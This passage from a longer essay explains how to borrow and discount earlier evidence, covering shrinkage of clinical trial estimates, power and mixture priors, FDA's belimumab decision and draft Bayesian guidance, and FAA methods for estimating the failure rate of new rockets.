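| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 | 87% | 99% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 1.16 | 89% | 100% | 86% |

A significant trial is therefore a good guide to whether a treatment helps or harms, but not to the size of the effect. The first row shows that results just short of significance overstate the effect too. A second trial would fail to confirm a result with a P value of 0.003 about four times in ten, so such a failure is not by itself a sign that the first result was due to chance.

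This prior shrinks weak results more than strong ones. Based on calculations from the published mixture, an evaluator should keep about 55% of an estimate with a z-value of 1, 64% at 2, 85% at 5 and 97% at 10. The heart drug has a z-value of −2, so its odds ratio after shrinkage is 0.68. That is close to the 0.72 from the ten similar drugs, even though the priors are very different. The Cochrane prior is centered on no benefit but allows for large effects, while the class prior is centered on a modest benefit and allows only small departures from it.

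Van Zwet and colleagues applied their estimator to ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial that compared two ways of guiding treatment for septic shock. The death rate under the new strategy was 0.75 times the rate under the other, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.02. Because the interval included 1, the investigators concluded that the new strategy had not reduced deaths. The estimator shrinks the ratio toward 1, to 0.84, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.07, but the probability that the new strategy reduces deaths is still 91%.

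### Testing the shrunken estimates

Nobody knows the true effects, which makes it hard to check whether shrinkage brings estimates closer to them. Van Zwet, Tian and Tibshirani (2024), in *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, got round this by using the fact that Cochrane groups trials of the same treatment together. Let *T* be an estimate from one trial and *T*₀ an unbiased estimate from the others. Since their errors are independent,

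$$E(T-T_0)^2 = E(T-\theta)^2 + E(T_0-\theta)^2$$

where θ is the true effect. The last term is the same whether *T* is the raw estimate or the shrunken one, so it cancels when the two are compared. The difference in their accuracy is therefore measurable without knowing θ.

The shrunken estimates did better across all trials and among the statistically significant ones. In *Bayesians moving from defense to offense*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, van Zwet estimates that shrinkage cut the average squared error by about half, roughly what doubling the size of every trial would achieve.

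In their work on single studies, van Zwet and colleagues also tested the intervals on a simulated copy of the database. The usual 95% interval from one trial contained the treatment's average effect across similar trials only 82% of the time, and 63% of the time when the result was significant. Intervals that allowed for the spread between trials contained it 93% of the time overall and 94% when the result was significant.

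These gains are averages. The same simulations show that shrinkage improves estimates of small effects but worsens estimates of large ones, so it will underestimate the benefit of the occasional breakthrough. The tests also use the database that supplied the prior, so they show that the method suits trials like those already in Cochrane, but future trials could differ.

### How often new treatments win

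The Cochrane z-values are almost symmetrical around zero. We can learn little about new treatments from this alone, because the data don't record whether a positive value is good or bad for the patient. But van Zwet and colleagues note that *Trial unpredictability yields predictable therapy gains*, a 2013 analysis of 860 Phase 3 trials by Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues, also found near-symmetry. If results are symmetrical around "no difference", a new treatment does better than its comparator only about half the time.

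The failure of many new treatments to beat older ones in trials is less discouraging than it sounds, because doctors can ethically assign patients to treatments at random only while they are unsure which is better. If new treatments nearly always proved better, doctors would have little reason for doubt and patients would have little reason to accept the older ones.

"Better" here means better by any amount, so the figure isn't comparable with the approval rates in the previous section. The figure also depends on what the new treatment is compared with. An evaluator predicting how a new drug will do against the best existing treatment has good reason to centre the prior near zero. The ten heart drugs were tested against a placebo, so a prior centred on a benefit makes sense for them.

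### Missing trials and abandoned drugs

These predictions depend on the record of past trials, which is incomplete. Companies abandon disappointing drugs, and researchers are less likely to publish trials that show no effect. These gaps can badly distort a prior, as a small calculation shows.

In a hypothetical large class of drugs, the true log odds ratios average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Researchers test each drug in a trial with a standard error of 0.3, and journals publish only the trials that find a significant benefit, which is about one in 20. The published odds ratios average about 0.48, while the true odds ratios average 0.80 for those drugs and 1 for the whole class.

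The gap between 0.48 and 0.80 is exaggeration, which shrinkage can correct if the evaluator knows the true mean and spread. The gap between 0.80 and 1 is survival bias. The right average is 0.80 for a drug that has already passed the same hurdle, and 1 for a drug about to enter its first trial. Nobody could learn the second figure from the published trials, even by pooling them, because they all passed that hurdle. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, make this criticism of using meta-analyses to plan new studies.

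People disagree about how much of this affects the Cochrane prior. A commenter on *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* reminded Gelman that he had once called it hopeless to infer true effects from a collection of published P values. Gelman answered that he had been criticising the use of an uncurated set of papers, whereas Cochrane reviewers collect randomised trials and don't select them for significance.

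Cochrane reviewers look for unpublished trials but may miss some, and Van Zwet and colleagues accept that the database probably has some publication bias. They expect the true power of trials to be even lower than they estimated, and the exaggeration of effects even greater. If so, the Cochrane prior shrinks estimates too little, and correcting for the bias would strengthen the case for shrinkage. Djulbegovic and colleagues included unpublished trials, so selective publication is a less likely explanation for the even split they found between new and standard treatments.

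### Whether "all trials" is too broad

The Cochrane trials range from surgery to psychotherapy, so a cardiologist may reasonably question whether most of them are relevant to a heart drug. In a 2020 draft of their paper, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expected this objection from both main schools of statistics and offered the prior as a calibration point. The probability of success from the Cochrane prior is a lower bound if an evaluator's other information is encouraging, and an upper bound if it is discouraging.

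A more technical problem is that a prior measured in standard errors depends on the size of the trial. Under the Cochrane prior, the median true effect is 0.83 standard errors in either direction. The heart drug's trial has a standard error of 0.3, so the median effect is a log odds ratio of about 0.25. If the company had run a trial nine times as large, the standard error would have been 0.1, and the same prior would have implied a median effect of about 0.08, two thirds smaller for the same drug.

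Van Zwet and colleagues point out that investigators usually make trials only as large as they need to detect the effect they anticipate, so large trials tend to study treatments with small effects. This reasoning fails when a company runs a large trial simply because it can afford one. The prior in *Meta-analysis with a single study* avoids the problem by describing effects in units that don't depend on trial size.

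### Drugs with a convincing mechanism

A company may object that its drug is not a typical case. The drug might block the protein that causes the disease, for example, so the company may think it unfair to shrink its result towards those of weaker treatments. A commenter on Gelman's blog made a similar complaint on behalf of researchers who challenge a prevailing theory with a better study. Van Zwet replied that such a researcher could build the study's advantages into the prior, but that a sceptical reader might prefer to treat it like any other study. Another commenter added that all researchers would claim their study was special, including those whose studies are already in the database.

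That last point seems decisive to me because the record already includes many drugs whose makers had a convincing story. Such a story justifies a higher prior only if drugs with equally good stories succeeded more often than the rest. Genetic support for a drug's target meets this condition, as the previous section described, but most claims about mechanism have no such track record.

For those cases, Gelman and colleagues suggest starting from the effect the treatment would have if it worked as intended, then reducing it. Suppose a pill should lower blood pressure by 12 points in a patient who responds fully. Real responses will range from about 0 to 12, so the estimate becomes the midpoint, 6. Assuming that half of the patients get no effect at all, perhaps because they don't take the pill or can't metabolise it, lowers the expected average to 3 points, a quarter of the starting figure.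 They tried versions of the exercise on three researchers, who liked it, but did not check against past trials whether a quarter is the right fraction.

The choice of prior matters most when the trial is small. If the evaluator accepts the company's argument and moves the prior mean for the heart drug from −0.2 to −0.4, the combined odds ratio changes from 0.72 to 0.63. With the larger trial, it changes only from 0.59 to 0.57.

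### Mayo's objection to "exaggeration"

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo rejects the idea that significance tests exaggerate effects. In *‘Low power’ and an all too standard error* (2026), she argues that the error is treating a barely significant result as the best estimate of the effect. In her view, a test supports only a claim that the effect is larger than some value. If the trial had little power to detect an effect of a given size, a significant result is good evidence that the true effect is larger than that size.

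Mayo's reasoning applies to the heart drug. If the drug were only as good as the class average, a trial of this size would give a result of 0.55 or better only 9% of the time. She would count this as fairly good evidence that the drug is better than average. She would not infer that it is better than 0.55, because that method would be wrong half the time. *How not to turn power on its head* (2026), an earlier post on her blog, works through a similar example.

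Mayo commented on Gelman's blog that a proper estimate would be the end of the confidence interval rather than the observed result. Van Zwet replied that this is itself a very extreme form of shrinkage. For the heart drug, the end nearer to no effect is 0.99, while the class prior gives 0.72. Mayo is right that a careful reader of a test would not be misled by the observed figure. But anyone weighing the drug's benefit against its price or side effects needs an estimate of the benefit's size, and a bound so close to no effect is a poor one.

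Mayo and van Zwet also disagree about which frequencies matter. Mayo's method gives 91% confidence that the drug is better than the class average, meaning that the method would be right at least 91% of the time if researchers repeated the trial. Combining the trial with the class prior gives a probability of 77%, meaning that 77% of drugs from this class with a similar trial result really are better than average. This figure is lower because drugs much better than average are rare in the class, so luck explains more of the good results. Van Zwet argued in the same exchange that the second kind of frequency is more relevant to interpreting a particular trial. He seems right when the aim is to decide about this drug, provided that the class is well chosen. A badly chosen class would make the 77% wrong but wouldn't affect the 91%.

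## Weighting evidence from cases that are only partly alike

The previous section gave the ten heart drugs equal weight because nothing showed that any of them was more like the new drug than the others. Often, though, an evaluator has only one or two earlier studies and can list how they differ from the new one. For example, the earlier patients may have been adults and the new ones children, or doctors may have since improved the standard treatment. Statisticians use *borrowing* to mean including earlier data in a new analysis, and *discounting* to mean giving those data less weight than new data.

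In its draft guidance on Bayesian trials, FDA sorts most discounting methods into two kinds. Static methods fix the amount of borrowing in advance, while dynamic methods borrow less when the old and new results disagree.

### A fixed discount

The best-known static method is the *power prior*. It raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D_0, a_0) \propto L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

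Here θ is the unknown quantity, *D*₀ the earlier data, *L* their likelihood, π₀ the prior held before those data, and *a*₀ the exponent that sets the discount.

Suppose 20 of 100 control patients in an earlier trial responded to the standard treatment. A new trial has 25 control patients, and the evaluator wants to estimate their response rate. With a flat starting prior of Beta(1, 1), the power prior is Beta(1 + 20*a*₀, 1 + 80*a*₀).

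- An exponent of 0 leaves the flat prior, so the earlier patients count for nothing.
- An exponent of 0.5 gives Beta(11, 41), as if the earlier trial had been half the size, with 10 responders among 50 patients.
- An exponent of 1 gives Beta(21, 81), so each earlier patient counts as much as a new one.

Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *From priors to performance* that the earlier data's effective sample size is therefore roughly the exponent times the number of earlier patients. The exponent changes how tightly the prior is concentrated around the old response rate of 20%, but it can't correct that rate if the evaluator knows the rate is too low for today's patients.

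Choosing the exponent looks like guesswork, but it is possible to derive one from the between-case spread. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, note that with a single outside source the power prior is equivalent to a hierarchical model. If true response rates average *p* and vary from trial to trial with standard deviation τ, the old and new rates each depart from the average, so the difference between them has variance 2τ². The matching exponent for *n*₀ earlier patients is approximately

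$$a_0 = \frac{1}{1 + 2n_0\tau^2/[p(1-p)]}$$

With a response rate of 20% and a spread of 5 percentage points, the exponent for 100 earlier patients is 0.24, so they count as 24 new patients. For 10,000 earlier patients the exponent is 0.003, so they count as 32. Applying an exponent of 0.5 to the larger trial would add the equivalent of 5,000 patients to a control group of 25. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the earlier study.

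### A discount that responds to the new data

A fixed discount offers little protection if the earlier data are badly misleading. If 12 of the 25 new controls (48%) respond, the power prior with an exponent of 0.5 still gives an estimate of 30%. Statisticians call this *prior-data conflict*, meaning that the new data would be surprising if the prior were right.

One dynamic method puts a prior on the exponent itself, so that the new data help to set it. The *robust mixture prior* is simpler. It combines two distributions, one built from the earlier data and one that is vague:

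$$\pi(\theta) = w\,\text{Beta}(21, 81) + (1-w)\,\text{Beta}(1, 1)$$

The starting weight *w* expresses how probable the evaluator thinks it is that the earlier data apply to the new patients. When new results arrive, Bayes' rule updates the weight as it would update the probability of any hypothesis:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w\,L_H}{w\,L_H + (1-w)\,L_V}$$

*L*_H is the probability of the new result under the component based on the earlier data, and *L*_V is its probability under the vague component. The earlier data gain weight if *L*_H is greater than *L*_V.

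In this example, the component based on the earlier data starts with a weight of 0.5. Under the vague component, Beta(1, 1), every number of responders from 0 to 25 is equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%. Under the component based on the earlier data, the probability of 5 responders out of 25 is 17.6%, and the probability of 12 is only 0.36%. If there are 5 responders, the weight rises to 0.176/(0.176 + 0.038), or 0.82. If there are 12, it falls to 0.0036/(0.0036 + 0.038), or about 0.09.

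| Method | Estimate if 5 of 25 respond (20%) | If 8 respond (32%) | If 12 respond (48%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing (exponent 0) | 22% | 33% | 48% |
| Power prior, exponent 0.5 | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| Full borrowing (exponent 1) | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| Mixture, starting weight 0.5 | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| New weight on the earlier data | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

With 5 responders, the mixture gives much the same result as the power prior, and with 12 it gives the earlier data almost no weight. In the middle column, the response rate of 32% is well above the old 20%, yet the weight on the earlier data rises from 0.5 to 0.65. With only 25 patients, a gap that size could easily be luck, and the old data still predict the result better than a component in which every rate is equally plausible. The weight falls below its starting value only at 10 responders, or 40%. The mixture therefore protects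 against large conflicts between the old and new data, but not always against moderate ones.

### What a starting weight means

The effect of the starting weight depends on how vague the vague component is, so a weight of 0.5 can't be read simply as an even chance that the old data apply, or settled just by asking experts. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues argue in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2026) that the weight and the vagueness have to be chosen together.

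The updating rule explains why. A response rate can't go below 0 or above 1, but many other quantities, such as the logarithm of an odds ratio, have no limits, so a vague component for one of these can be as wide as the evaluator likes. The wider it is, the less probability it gives to any particular result. Making it ten times as wide has almost the same effect as multiplying the starting odds on the earlier data by ten. Ratta and colleagues tried a variance of 10¹⁰⁰ with a starting weight of 0.5, and the weight on the earlier data went to 1 however badly they conflicted with the new data. This is a form of *Lindley's paradox*, in which an extremely vague hypothesis loses to a more specific one, even if the specific one fits the data poorly.

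The common remedy is to add a vague component that carries about as much information as one patient. Ratta and colleagues found that when the conflict is extreme, the mixture drops the earlier data, but the vague component itself pulls the estimate for a small control group towards the wrong value. The false positive rate then climbs towards 100%. They prefer a very wide component with a starting weight small enough to compensate.

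An evaluator who gives the weight its own prior, so that it can be estimated from the data, still has to choose the average of that prior. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) proved in *WAIC-Optimized Weight Gating for Mixture Priors in External Data Borrowing* that only this average affects the estimate of θ. Treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely therefore gives the same estimate as fixing the weight at 0.5.

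### Belimumab in children with lupus

The FDA had to decide how much weight to give earlier data when it considered belimumab, a lupus drug, for children. In lupus, the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Belimumab is an antibody that shortens the lives of the cells responsible. The FDA had approved it for adults in 2011 and required the company to run a trial in children, who had no FDA-approved lupus drug.

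Childhood lupus is rare. FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a case study for developers of drugs for rare diseases, describes how the company planned to enroll 100 patients aged 5 to 17, loosened the entry criteria when recruitment was difficult, and ended up with 93. The company had based its target on how many children it could realistically recruit, and even 100 would have been too few for a conventional test of whether the drug worked.

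After a year, 52.8% of the children on belimumab had responded, against 43.6% of those on placebo. To count as a responder, a child had to improve by at least four points on a scale of disease activity, without getting worse on two other measures, dropping out or meeting the trial's definition of treatment failure. The odds ratio was 1.5 (95% interval 0.6 to 3.5). (One table in the case study misprints it as 2.5, but the response counts give about 1.45.) The result favoured belimumab but was inconclusive. Taken alone, it implies about an 81% probability that the drug helps children at all.

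The two adult trials had been much larger. At the same dose, their odds ratios were 1.5 (1.1 to 2.1) and 1.8 (1.3 to 2.6). FDA asked the company for an analysis that borrowed from them through a robust mixture prior, which combined the adult result with a sceptical distribution centred on no effect and carrying only as much information as a few patients would provide. The analysts tried every starting weight for the adult data from 0 to 1, rather than choosing one. The posterior probability of benefit reached 97.5% once that weight was at least 0.55. Pottackal, Travis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Application of Bayesian Statistics to Support Approval of Intravenous Belimumab in Children* that the 97.5% threshold corresponds to the usual standard of a 2.5% one-sided error rate.

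FDA's reviewers then had to decide whether it was reasonable to think there was at least a 55% probability that the drug works similarly in children and adults. They judged that it was, because the disease follows a similar course in both groups and the children had similar levels of the drug in their blood. The trials also used the same measure of response and similar entry criteria, and the children on belimumab had fewer severe flares than those on placebo. FDA approved the drug for children in April 2019.

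The published odds ratios allow a rough calculation of how much the adult data contributed. It treats each estimate as normal on the log scale and gives the sceptical component a standard deviation of 2.5, which reproduces the 0.55 threshold. Before the children's trial began, a weight of 0.55 implied a 77.5% probability of benefit, because benefit was almost certain if the adult data applied and as likely as not if they didn't. The children's results raised the weight to about 0.87 and the probability to 97.5%.

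The reconstruction also shows that the children's trial, with only 93 patients, was too small to count much against the drug unless its result was extreme. If it had found no difference between belimumab and placebo, the weight on the adult data would still have risen, to about 0.79, and the probability of benefit would have been 90%. The weight would have fallen only if the odds ratio had been below about 0.7, with belimumab doing clearly worse than placebo.

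The 55% threshold also depends on the sceptical component. If that component's standard deviation were 5 instead of 2.5, the threshold would fall to about 38%, and if it were 1.25, the threshold would rise to about 70%. A reviewer asked only whether 55% is a fair estimate of similarity therefore can't see everything the answer depends on.

A more troubling problem is that the reviewers judged the weight after they knew the results. The analysts calculated the 0.55 threshold from the children's data, as the weight at which the drug passed, instead of setting it in advance. If the odds ratio had been 1.2, the same calculation would have given a threshold of about 0.74. Nobody can know whether the reviewers would have called 0.74 reasonable too.

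FDA gives the consistency of the children's results with the adults' as one reason borrowing was appropriate. But the updating rule already raises the weight when the results agree, so a reviewer who also uses that agreement to justify a high starting weight counts the same evidence twice. Only evidence other than the children's outcomes, such as the drug levels and the course of the disease, can properly support the starting weight.

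In FDA's defence, much of that evidence didn't depend on the outcomes. The agency also published the posterior probability for every weight, which is more open than picking a single weight after the fact. A reader who thinks 40% is fairer can see that the result then falls short. Still, a 97.5% probability that depends on a weight judged afterwards is weaker evidence than one from a plan fixed in advance. Pottackal and colleagues, who all worked at FDA, called the analysis post hoc and wrote that the approach would be more useful if pre-specified. FDA's case study advises companies to plan such analyses before they see the data.

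### FDA's 2026 draft guidance

The draft guidance of January 2026 would turn that advice into a general procedure for trials meant to support approval. FDA (2026) asked in the *Federal Register* for comments by 13 March. The agency's page marks the guidance as a draft, not for implementation, and the agency appears not to have issued a final version.

Before a company can borrow from earlier data, it has to show that the data are relevant. FDA asks whether the earlier and new trials match in their patients, treatments, outcomes and methods of measurement, and in how they handled events such as a patient stopping the drug. It also asks how old the data are and whether standard care has changed since. It prefers comparisons between randomised groups to figures from a single group, because a difference between trials may affect both randomised groups equally and leave the gap between them unchanged.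 It also wants data on individual patients where possible, so that analysts can adjust for known differences. In a proposed trial in children with multiple sclerosis, for example, the company modelled how relapse rates change with age to make the adult data more relevant.

Other provisions guard against selective borrowing. The company should set its criteria for including studies before it searches for them, describe every source it used, and explain why it left others out. It should include evidence that gives reason to doubt the drug. In some cases, FDA suggests that the company settle on its borrowing method before seeing the results of the trials that will supply the data. James Travis, an FDA statistician who also worked on the belimumab analysis, says in FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that data borrowed to support an approval should ideally be as good as those from a Phase 3 trial.

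The company must then say how strongly the prior influences the result. It can report the effect the prior alone would predict, and the prior's effective sample size, in absolute terms and relative to the size of the new trial. Under dynamic borrowing, the effective sample size depends on the trial's results, so FDA wants the company to report it before the trial for the whole range of plausible results, and again after the trial ends. The company should also repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors, including one that borrows little or nothing.

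To prepare for prior-data conflict, FDA wants simulations of what would happen if the true effect in the new patients differed from the prior by various amounts, including if the drug did nothing for them. The draft explains that when companies borrow from adults to study children, they usually need to discount the adult data, because otherwise those data would often meet the criteria for success by themselves and the children's results could hardly change the conclusion.

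FDA sets no numerical limit on borrowing and leaves the amount to discussion of each case. Such discussions can succeed. In 2022, FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The main analysis of its Phase 3 trial borrowed from its Phase 2 trial. Under the draft's procedure, someone would still have to make the judgement the belimumab reviewers made, but before the results could influence it.

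### The dispute over false positives

Regulators traditionally ask how often a trial design would lead them to approve a drug that doesn't work. Statisticians call this the *Type I error rate*, and FDA's usual limit is 2.5% for a one-sided test. The main objection to borrowing is that it can't give users what they want while keeping that rate fixed.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues use the example of a cancer drug tested in 40 children, for which a 20% response rate would be of no interest. A conventional test at the 5% significance level requires at least 13 responders for success. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults (30%) responded. An analyst who borrows from the adult data declares success if there is a posterior probability above 95% that the children's response rate exceeds 20%. With a power prior whose exponent is 0.5, this requires 12 responders. With an adaptive version, which sets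 the exponent by how well the adult data fit the children's, it requires 11.

| Method | Responders needed out of 40 | Chance of success if the true rate is 20% | Chance of success if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4% | 42% |
| Power prior, exponent 0.5 | 12 | 9% | 56% |
| Adaptive power prior | 11 | 16% | 69% |

Borrowing raises both the trial's power to detect a drug that works and its false-positive rate. If the analyst then requires a higher posterior probability to bring the false-positive rate back below 5%, the trial again needs at least 13 responders to succeed, and the gain in power disappears.

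Kopp-Schneider and colleagues prove that, for many common trial designs, borrowing from adult results cannot make a children's trial more powerful without raising its false-positive rate. The adult results are already fixed when the children's trial begins, so any borrowing rule, however elaborate, amounts to a list of the children's results that will count as success. For these designs, statistical theory shows that the conventional test is already the most powerful rule at its false-positive rate.

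Dynamic borrowing can also have this problem. It uses the adult data only when the children's results agree with them, but results can agree by chance. If the drug's true response rate in children is 20%, some trials will still produce 11 or 12 responders out of 40, which is close to the adult rate. The adaptive power prior then counts the adult data in full, even though they are misleading.

In its draft, FDA accepts that borrowing usually raises the false-positive rate, but it recommends against using that increase to measure how much a prior contributes. The calculation assumes the drug has no effect, while a company that borrows positive results assumes those results are relevant, so FDA calls it "philosophically inconsistent" to judge the prior this way. FDA also notes that dynamic methods borrow less when the observed effect is close to zero, which limits the harm from borrowing. Where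 FDA and the company agree not to hold a design to the usual false-positive rate, they can instead use the probability that a positive conclusion is correct, averaged over plausible effects.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the proof covers dynamic methods as well. The first is central to the disagreement. Suppose that 80 of every 100 drugs like this one work in children, with a response rate of 30%, and the other 20 have a rate of 20%. Without borrowing, the trials would reach the wrong conclusion for 47 of the 100 drugs, mostly by missing ones that work. With the adaptive power prior, they would reach the wrong conclusion for 28. But if only 20 in 100 work, borrowing increases the number of wrong conclusions from 15 to 19. Whether borrowing helps therefore depends on how often drugs in the reference class that work in adults also work in children.

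Kopp-Schneider and colleagues similarly favour borrowing when the earlier data are trustworthy, and want regulators to give up strict control of false positives in such cases. They note that the FDA has done so before, when it agreed to epilepsy trials that used historical controls, although such designs can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 100%. *Bayesian methods*, a paper about sepsis trials, defends a plan to analyse the TIGRIS trial with a prior from an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, but acknowledges that the prior offers no advantage to anyone who puts control of false positives first. According to Ji, the statistician Frank Harrell objects to tying Bayesian decisions to error rates at all, because decision-makers need the probability that the drug in question works.

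That argument is sound for an evaluator who chose the prior honestly and bears the consequences. With a regulator, though, the company that proposes the prior also profits from approval. A bad prior can't affect the conventional limit on false positives, an advantage the limit shares with Mayo's method in the previous section. Borrowing makes most sense where waiting for more data isn't realistic, as in childhood lupus, and where people without a stake in the outcome have checked the earlier data. FDA's draft offers some protection against a bad prior by requiring simulations of a drug with no effect, even when it doesn't hold the design to the 2.5% limit.

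### Judging a source without looking at its results

In recent work, Zhou and colleagues propose checking whether historical data deserve trust before borrowing from them. In their made-up trial, 46.6% of treated patients and 43.5% of controls respond, a difference that is not significant (P = 0.105). In the historical data, only 40% of controls had responded. Three existing mixture methods borrow enough from those data to lower the estimated response rate for the current controls, which makes the treatment look better and the result significant. Zhou and colleagues would first check whether full borrowing predicts the current controls better than no borrowing does. If it does, the mixture method sets the weight given to the historical data; otherwise, the weight is zero.

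This is a stricter test of agreement, but agreement can mislead. Pan (2026), in *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, shows why with two simulated sources of historical controls. Both record a response rate of 37%, compared with 30% for current controls. In one source, the rate really is 37%, for unknown reasons. In the other, it is 30%, but the records wrongly list one in ten non-responders as responders. No method can tell the two apart from the results alone, but someone who knows how the clinics recorded responses can, and would refuse to use the second source.

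In Pan's procedure, the evaluator first defines the target by specifying the patients, the treatment, the outcome and when follow-up starts. The evaluator then compares each source with that target, without considering how well the results agree. The evaluator includes sources with no known problem as they are, corrects and includes those with problems that the available data can fix, and excludes those with serious problems that the data can't fix. Suppose a registry of patients who received a cell therapy starts follow-up at infusion, but the new trial starts it at enrolment. If the registry kept the earlier dates and the records of patients who became too ill to be infused, the evaluator can rebuild the comparison. Otherwise, the registry is unusable for this purpose, however similar its results look.

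Pan tested the procedure on simulated trials with 50 treated patients and 25 controls, using a mixture prior with a starting weight of 0.5. In the worst case of faulty records, with 250 historical controls and one non-responder in five listed as a responder, the mixture prior underestimated the treatment's benefit by 4.8 percentage points. Leaving out the historical controls reduced the error to 0.6 points. In another case, the historical controls included too many patients with a good outlook. Comparing similar patients before borrowing from the historical data cut the error from 1.9 points to 0.8.

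The procedure can't detect differences that nobody knows about. Pan simulated historical controls with a response rate of 15% instead of 30% and no visible flaw. As their number grew from 50 to 250, their average weight fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. Their influence still increased, because a larger source counts for more at the same weight. The false-positive rate rose from 6.6% to 10%, against a target of 2.5%. With full pooling, it would have been 63%.

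Pan also decided in advance which simulated sources were sound, so the study doesn't show whether real evaluators would sort real sources correctly or agree with one another. The belimumab reviewers would probably have accepted the adult trials, which measured the same outcome in the same way. A harder test would be a source that some experts consider repairable and others would exclude. Nobody has yet measured how often experts disagree in this way.

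## Estimating the failure rate of a new machine

The FDA could study 93 children before deciding about belimumab, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches, has to decide whether a new rocket may fly before it has ever flown. eCFR's *Safety Requirements* limits the risk to the public from a launch to 0.0001 expected casualties, or an average of one casualty per 10,000 such launches. The operator calculates expected casualties by multiplying the chance of each kind of failure by the casualties it would cause and adding up the results. If a failure would cause 0.002 casualties on average, a rocket with a 5% chance of failing just meets the limit, and one with a 10% chance exceeds it.

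### Which earlier rockets count

The rules require the operator to start from past cases. For a vehicle or stage with fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for all earlier flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once the vehicle or stage has flown twice, the estimate must account for all of its own flights.

The rules do not define "similar circumstances". In August 2025 the FAA invited comments on a draft circular that does, and it appears not to have issued a final version. *Probability of Failure Analysis* (FAA, 2025) tells operators to compare the vehicle, including its propellants, boosters and control system; the organisation, including its safety programme and experience; and the approach to reliability. The approach matters because companies that learn by flying early and failing have more early failures than those that try to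 remove every weakness before launch. The class can change during a flight. A winged vehicle returning from orbit may resemble a capsule while it is under the heaviest loads, but not while it glides.

An operator can give each past flight a weight from 0 (not at all similar) to 1 (equivalent), and this weight works like the exponent of a power prior. The FAA recommends lower weights for earlier vehicles with little public information, but offers no formula for choosing them.

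The operator also has to score each past flight, and FAA's definition of failure concerns public safety rather than the mission. A satellite that reaches orbit and then doesn't work is not a launch failure. A rocket that badly underperforms counts as a failure even if it reaches orbit because its payload was light, since the same fault could bring it down with a heavier load. If a rocket explodes during its first stage, the later stages get no score, because the flight didn't test them. FAA also allows half-failures. For example, if a fuel leak destroys a booster after landing but could have destroyed it during either of two earlier burns, each burn can count as half a failure and half a success.

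The FAA wants evidence that the features used to define a class make a difference to the failure rate. In its example, new vehicles from new operators failed in 19 of their first 67 flights. The FAA divides these flights into three groups according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. The groups had 10 failures in 14 flights, 4 in 27 and 5 in 26. The likely range for the first group's failure rate barely overlaps the others, so that group should be its own class. The other two are too similar to separate. An operator could still try many groupings and keep a convenient one, so the FAA also asks for a logical reason behind each criterion, which rules out arbitrary groupings such as every fourth flight.

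The estimated failure rate also depends on what counts as new. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) counted 5 failures in 18 launches of new rockets by experienced developers worldwide, or 28%, and 8 in 11 by developers who had never had a success. To be cautious, the guide started from the upper end of a 60% confidence interval, about 40% for the experienced group. A later NASA count put the failure rate for experienced developers at only 10%, probably partly because NASA also treated an existing rocket as new if it had a different engine, upper stage or set of boosters.

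### Building an estimate from parts

Engineers can also estimate the risk with *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which they trace the chains of faults that could destroy a machine and combine the probabilities of those faults. For new rockets, the results have been too optimistic. Williams, Ross and Nieberding point out in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that studies of the Space Shuttle made a dozen years after its first launch still gave failure probabilities many times lower than the real ones.

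Human error causes failures that calculations based on hardware tend to leave out. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong exponent in the flight software. Colleagues who checked the software missed the mistake, testers used default values instead of the ones meant for the flight, and launch-site staff noticed something odd but didn't pursue it. Testing the reliability of each component would not have predicted these mistakes.

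Williams and colleagues instead had experts score a programme on the human causes of earlier failures. For the Titan IV with a Centaur upper stage, their method predicted a failure rate of 4.46%, and the actual rate was 6.67%. The total was close, but the scores for individual causes were often wrong, which makes the agreement less impressive.

NASA's method still divides the machine into parts but takes the failure rates from real flights. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) counted 15 failures in 151 launches among the first two flights of new rockets from experienced US developers. They assigned each failure to a part, then estimated the risk for an imaginary rocket with more engines than average.

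| Part | Failures per part flown | Number on the new rocket | Chance that at least one fails | After credit for proven parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (flight electronics and software) | 2 in 151 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 in 203 | 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Solid-fuel motors | 1 in 161 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 in 148 | 2 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Stage separation | 3 in 220 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
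| Separation of the nose cone | 3 in 149 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Steering of engines and motors | 1 in 512 | 7 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Whole rocket | 15 in 151 launches | | 13.4% | 9.0% |

The bottom row is the chance that at least one part fails, which is slightly less than the sum of the rows above it. The estimate of 13.4% is higher than the average of 10% because this rocket has more parts that can fail. This more detailed estimate is also less precise, because each part's rate is based on three failures at most.

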